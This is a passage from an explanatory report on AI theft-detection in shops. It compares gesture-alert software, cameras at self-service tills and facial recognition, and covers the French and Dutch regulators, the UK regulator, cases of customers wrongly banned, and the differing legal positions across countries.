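That fairly describes an owner who can decide to let a bottle of wine go, but an employee whose manager has received the same alert may feel less free. More accurate software would spare her awkward conversations with honest customers, but a larger share of the people she approached would really be stealing, and they may be more likely to turn aggressive. Supporters of the bill point out that theft and aggression already wear staff down. An early alert also lets an employee fetch a colleague first. Whether the software makes the job safer probably depends more on the shop's instructions to staff than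 on the software's error rate.

A less visible issue is the treatment of the workers who label the footage. Regol told the Assembly that suppliers had either used underpaid people in poor countries to teach the software what theft looks like or let it learn from biometric data, which the law forbids. The first claim is consistent with the accounts of annotators in Madagascar. But biometric data is not the only alternative to human labelling, because university researchers have trained models on unlabelled stick figures without identifying anyone. Asked about annotators, Midy pointed to the bill's ban on using shop footage for training. The ban would protect French customers' images but would not improve the pay or hours of the people who label other footage.

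### Theft from need

Saulignac told the committee that in France in 2026 more and more people were stealing, sometimes to feed themselves, and that no camera had ever solved poverty. Coulomme claimed that the great majority of thefts met a vital need. Neither cited figures on why people steal, and at least one thief, the man who relabelled expensive wine in Bordeaux, was not stealing to eat. Coulomme's colleague Martin claimed that most theft is opportunistic, which is compatible with Coulomme's claim, since a hungry person can take an opportunity, but is not evidence for it.

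Élisabeth de Maistre replied that shops pass the cost of theft on to honest customers through higher prices. She said that tolerating theft does not protect the most vulnerable and is unfair to everyone who obeys the rules. PERIFEM also told the CNIL that theft directly affects prices and purchasing power. Higher food prices hurt poor households most, because they spend a larger share of their income on food.

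The saving from the software would usually be small, though. In a shop that loses 1 percent of its sales to theft, cutting those losses by 20 percent saves 20 cents for every €100 of sales, before the shop pays for the subscription. With the highest figures supporters cite, losses of 4 percent and a reduction of 50 percent, the saving is €2. The shop might also keep some of the saving instead of passing it all on to customers.

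For someone who steals from need, the shop's response to an alert matters more than the alert itself. If a guard steps in before the till, the person leaves without the food and faces no criminal complaint. If the shop waits until they have passed the till and then calls the police, they may end up with a conviction and still be in need. The software makes both responses easier. The objection about poverty is mainly an argument for spending money on something else, and a shopkeeper can fairly answer that providing welfare is not his job.

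### What shoppers say in surveys

The most detailed figures on shoppers' opinions come from PERIFEM's OpinionWay poll, in which more than 80 percent accepted smart cameras in shops for the safety of people and goods, and more than 60 percent accepted them for convenience, such as shorter queues. In the same poll, 77 percent of French people favoured video surveillance in general and 86 percent favoured it in shopping centres. PERIFEM told the CNIL that these results were far from the "Big Brother" feeling that some groups described.

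The poll is reasonable evidence that most people do not object to cameras in shops on principle. But it comes from a trade body that wanted the software authorised, and the figures for smart cameras depend on how the question described them. It gave their purpose as "safety of people and goods", which is appealing and broader than the theft alerts in the bill. People might answer differently if told that the software analyses every customer's gestures and sometimes flags innocent people.

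De Maistre cited a CNIL study in which 68 percent of French people said that a lack of information about cameras and algorithms was a major obstacle to accepting them. This is consistent with the OpinionWay poll, because people can accept smart cameras and still want to know where they are. The finding is a reason not to install the cameras quietly, as some shops have done.

Neither result shows whether the software is fair. If false alerts mostly affect a small group, such as people who shop with a rucksack or a wheelchair, the large majority who have never triggered a false alert can easily support the software. A survey of people whom shop staff have approached after an alert would be more useful, though many of them will not know there was an alert.

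## How do checkout cameras and facial recognition in shops compare?

Gesture alerts, facial recognition and the cameras above self-service tills are all meant to reduce theft, but they analyse different things, make different mistakes and raise different legal problems. People confuse gesture alerts with both of the other systems. Several people have publicly described how supermarket staff wrongly treated them as thieves, but they were customers of British shops that use facial recognition.

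### What each system would notice

Software analysing footage from the aisle sent a gesture alert when the customer in Bordeaux slid a cheese into her coat. A till camera would probably have missed the cheese, because it films the scanner and the bagging area, and the cheese would still have been hidden in her coat. Facial recognition would also have missed it, because it compares customers' faces with a list of suspects. It would have sent an alert only if she was already on the list.

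Gesture software could not have caught the man who stuck €3 barcodes on €30 bottles of wine, because he hid nothing. A camera at a self-service till might have caught him. *Monitoring at Self-Service Checkouts and GDPR* (2025), an article by the Polish data protection consultancy ODO 24, describes till software that recognises products as well as following the customer's hands. Facial recognition could have warned the shop when he came back, but only after Freby had worked out what he was doing.

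### The Intermarché trial

The Connexion's *French supermarket trials tills with cameras to detect thefts* describes a trial at an Intermarché supermarket in the Var, in south-east France. The cameras point at customers' hands as they scan and bag their shopping. If the software detects a possible unscanned item, the screen shows the message "Are you sure you haven't forgotten anything?" If the customer doesn't react, the till locks until a member of staff unlocks it. Staff can replay the video.

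The customer therefore sees the message before any employee has to step in, whereas with gesture alerts, staff get a clip without the customer knowing. A customer who has left a bottle of water at the bottom of the basket can scan it, and nobody has to decide whether she was trying to steal it. If the software is wrong, she loses a few seconds, or perhaps a few minutes if the till locks. Nobody has accused her of anything, though the delay can still be embarrassing with a queue behind her.

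Laurent Hugou, the shop's manager, volunteered for the trial and called it conclusive. He said it had halved errors, with no problems among the 300 to 400 customers who used the tills each day. Those errors include forgotten items and unreadable barcodes as well as theft, so the figure does not show that theft fell by half. It is also unclear how he counted errors that nobody noticed before the cameras were installed.

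A till camera can reach a higher precision than gesture software with the same error rates, because honest mistakes count as correct detections. Suppose that 10 of 350 customers a day fail to scan something, and that the software catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. It displays 8 correct messages and about 7 false ones, a precision of 53 percent. In the earlier example of a shop where 1 percent of visits involved theft, the same error rates gave a precision of 29 percent. These numbers are invented, but people probably forget to scan items more often than they steal them.

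The manufacturer, Diebold Nixdorf, told The Connexion that its machines blur customers and confidential data and that the video is not kept long term. Staff can replay footage, so the system must store some of it for a while. The newspaper also reported that the CNIL had criticised the devices for failing to protect customers' data, but it named Veesion as their maker, so the criticism may have been about gesture alerts rather than the tills in the Var.

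### The CNIL's conditions for till cameras

ODO 24 gives a second-hand account of the rules for till cameras that the CNIL restated in May 2025:

- Customers should be able to switch the camera off themselves while they scan.
- Offering a staffed till instead may not be enough.
- Customers should be able to refuse the use of their data to improve the software. ODO 24 suggests a tick box on the till's screen.

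ODO 24 recommends a customer notice at the entrance and another at the till. It also advises against very sharp images, which could reveal the contents of a handbag or the details of a payment card.

A narrow field of view changes the legal assessment mainly because it lets shops respect customers' right to object. Software that covers a whole shop cannot leave out one customer without recognising her, and Nacera Bekhat of the CNIL told Baqué that a law for shop-wide theft detection would have to exclude the right to object. At a till, if a customer presses a button, the camera can stop analysing whoever is standing there until the payment goes through. The shop can therefore respect the right without identifying her or needing a new law.

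A narrow view also makes the analysis easier to justify as proportionate. The camera covers one customer for a minute or two, while she is doing something the shop has an obvious reason to check. It does not record her looking at products elsewhere in the shop, such as pregnancy tests, that could reveal private information. The footage is also easier to interpret. A customer who puts an item in her coat in an aisle may still intend to pay, whereas an item bagged without being scanned is already either a mistake or a theft.

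A thief can press the button too, so the camera would mostly catch forgetful customers, although staff could still carry out random checks. Checking everyone who switched the camera off would penalise customers for using their right, which the CNIL presumably does not intend.

ODO 24 considers the CNIL's approach somewhat too strict because other cameras usually film the whole shop anyway. They do, but ordinary cameras only record. If a customer switches off the till camera, she is still filmed, but software no longer assesses how she packs her bag.

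Filming only a small area does not by itself make a camera acceptable to the CNIL, which rejected tobacconists' age-checking cameras even though they did the same. Till cameras are easier to defend as necessary, because a shop cannot ask for a document to check whether a customer has scanned everything, the way a tobacconist can to check age. The shop would still have to explain why random checks are not enough.

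### Faces and watch lists in British shops

Sainsbury's, the second-largest supermarket chain in the United Kingdom, uses facial recognition from the company Facewatch. SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026) reported in July that the chain planned to expand its use from just over 55 shops to as many as 200 by the end of the year.

Facial recognition software turns each face into a set of numbers and measures how similar it is to the faces on a watch list. *Facial recognition in stores* (2026), published by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, explains that the system raises an alert when the similarity score is high enough. Somebody has to choose that threshold, as with gesture detection.

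Rare errors add up because the software checks everyone who comes in. If 200 shops each had 2,000 visits a day and the software wrongly matched one visitor in 10,000, it would make 40 false matches a day. Even if staff spotted nine out of ten of them by comparing the pictures, they would still approach four innocent people every day. A supplier could truthfully advertise such a system as 99.99 percent accurate. The real error rate could be higher or lower than in this example.

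Sainsbury's says that 90 percent of the people the system identifies do not return. This is weak evidence that theft has fallen. Those people may steal from another shop or send somebody whose face is not on the list. Anyone listed by mistake who stayed away would also count towards the 90 percent.

Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, called the expansion "shameful" and urged shoppers to boycott the chain.

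### How innocent customers get banned

SmarterArticles' blog post *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how three members of staff approached Warren Rajah in a Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London, one of them comparing his face with a phone. They took his shopping and told him to leave, in front of other customers and without an explanation. Sainsbury's later said that the alert was for someone else and staff had approached the wrong man. Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph to confirm that he was not on its list. The shop apologised and offered him a £75 voucher.

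Byron Long, 66, had a different problem at a B&M discount shop in Cardiff in April 2025. Staff told him he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods three weeks earlier. On that visit he had bought a £7 packet of cat treats, and the shop's footage confirmed that he had paid. The software seems to have recognised the right face, but someone had wrongly recorded him as a thief, so even perfect facial recognition would have flagged him.

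In August 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in East Dulwich, also in south London, refused to serve the comedian Matt Arnold and asked him to leave. The Slovenian technology magazine Monitor reports in *Samodejno prepoznavanje obrazov kupca v veleblagovnici po krivem obtožilo tatvine* (2026) that he saw a large red circle around his face on a screen as he left. The managers apologised the next day and told him that the system had misidentified him. *Sainsbury’s sticks with facial recognition despite “false shoplifter” controversy* (Neerman, 2026) covers what appears to be the same case, but reports that the company blamed human error.

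The two articles, published on the same day, also differ on what Sainsbury's did next. Monitor reports that the company paused the system, while Neerman reports that it was continuing the rollout. Both could be right if the pause applied only to some shops.

The complaints have continued. *Sainsbury's banned a 58-year-old customer…* (Crow's Nest, 2026), a news digest from 3 December, links to reports about a London woman who said Sainsbury's had banned her for life after the system mistook her for a shoplifter.

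Rajah and Long might not have had the same trouble without the software, even if "human error" accurately describes what happened to them. Staff approached Rajah because they had received an alert. Knowing the cause of each mistake still helps prevent the next one. Better training might have helped Rajah, and requiring stronger evidence before adding people to the list would have helped Long. If the software did mistake Arnold for someone else, the shop needs a higher threshold or a better model.

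A wrong entry on a watch list can also do more lasting harm than a false gesture alert. A gesture alert is about one movement, but a person wrongly put on a watch list can set off an alert on every visit to any shop that uses the list, until someone corrects the entry.

CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) advises customers to ask the shop in writing how to challenge the decision and to request their data under Article 15 of the UK GDPR, the version of the EU regulation that Britain kept after Brexit. They can also complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, as Big Brother Watch did on Long's behalf. A British customer at least knows to ask for any watch-list entry about them, whereas someone approached by a guard after a gesture alert may not know that there is a clip.

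### Why Britain allows what France forbids

The ICO has accepted facial recognition in shops in principle. In March 2023 it closed an investigation of Facewatch after the company made changes, and concluded that Facewatch had a legitimate purpose in using people's data to detect and prevent crime. The decision did not settle whether every shop uses the system proportionately, and it came well before Sainsbury's began its rollout.

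In France, Midy called facial recognition in shops illegal. Gesture software may avoid Article 9 of the GDPR, the rule on sensitive data, but facial recognition cannot, because its purpose is to identify people. It also has to process the faces of thousands of innocent customers to check them against a watchlist.

Article 9 allows exceptions, including one for substantial public interests recognised in national law. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 includes such an exception, under certain conditions, for preventing and detecting unlawful acts. France has no equivalent that shops can use, so the two countries can reach opposite results even though their versions of Article 9 are almost identical.

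### Jumbo's cameras in the Netherlands

Dutch supermarkets use the same gesture software as French ones, under the same EU regulation. Such Science's *AI cameras now target supermarket shoplifting* reports that 110 supermarkets in the Netherlands have Veesion's system. One user is Jumbo, a large chain that estimated its theft losses at €100 million in 2023 and was considering the software for hundreds of its shops.

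At the Jumbo supermarket in Hengelo, in the eastern Netherlands, Veesion's software analyses footage from 15 of the 47 cameras. The manager, Dennis Oude Alink, recalled a customer who filled a backpack with roast beef and other expensive meat in a quiet part of the shop, until the system alerted staff. The software also sends false alerts, for example near the croissants, which customers are supposed to put into bags.

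Analysing only a third of the cameras makes the system less intrusive than one that covers the whole shop. Bekhat said that systems covering "all or almost all of the store" need a law, so a French shop might argue that this does not apply to a system like Hengelo's. But the CNIL's position on cameras under the Internal Security Code does not depend on how many of them a shop connects. Customers who wanted to avoid the analysis would also need to know which 15 cameras it uses, and they would find it hard to avoid those cameras when buying meat.

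In December 2020, the Dutch data protection authority formally warned a supermarket that wanted to switch its facial recognition system back on to prevent shoplifting. Dutch law has an exception for security, but the authority did not think that protecting a supermarket was important enough to qualify. Its view of gesture alerts is less clear. Their use in 110 supermarkets does not show that it approves, since thousands of French shops use them against the CNIL's stated position.

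### One regulation, several answers

The GDPR does not list the cameras a shop may use, so regulators and courts have to judge necessity and proportionality case by case. The Dutch data protection authority and France's CNIL each oversee supermarkets in their own country, and they can weigh the same false alerts differently until the EU's Court of Justice gives a ruling that binds both countries.

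The CNIL's argument from the Internal Security Code also applies only in France, but its argument about the right to object is based on the GDPR and should apply equally in Hengelo.

Veesion has sought an EU-wide answer from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators and issues guidelines on interpreting the GDPR. In its October 2024 response to a board consultation, Veesion (2024) asked the board to state that relying on legitimate interest never requires a specific law, whatever the use of personal data. It called the CNIL's demand for such a law a "total contradiction with the spirit of the GDPR".

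Veesion is right that the GDPR does not generally require companies to get a law passed before they use a new technology. But this does not answer the CNIL's argument about the right to object, because under Article 23 only a legislative measure can restrict that right.

Differences in enforcement can also make the law look more varied than it is. A regulator may leave a practice alone because it accepts it, because nobody has complained or because it has more urgent work. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies, and a supplier can present the regulator's inaction as a sign that its product is legal.

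| | Gesture alerts across the shop | Cameras at self-service tills | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software analyses | Body movements and bags | Hands, products and scanning | Faces, compared with a watch list |
| Whom it covers | Everyone in view of a connected camera | The customer at the till | Everyone whose face the camera captures |
| What triggers an alert | A movement that resembles concealment | An item the customer seems not to have scanned | A match score above the threshold |
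| What an error does | Staff may watch or question an honest customer | A message appears, or the till locks | Staff may eject or ban the wrong person |
| Can a customer opt out? | Only by avoiding the cameras | Yes, if the shop follows the CNIL's advice | Only by avoiding the shop |
| Position in France | Unlawful without a specific law, according to the CNIL | Possible under conditions | Illegal in shops, according to Midy |
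| Position abroad | In use in the Netherlands; the regulator's view is unclear | Not compared here | Accepted in principle by the UK regulator; the Dutch one warned a supermarket against it |
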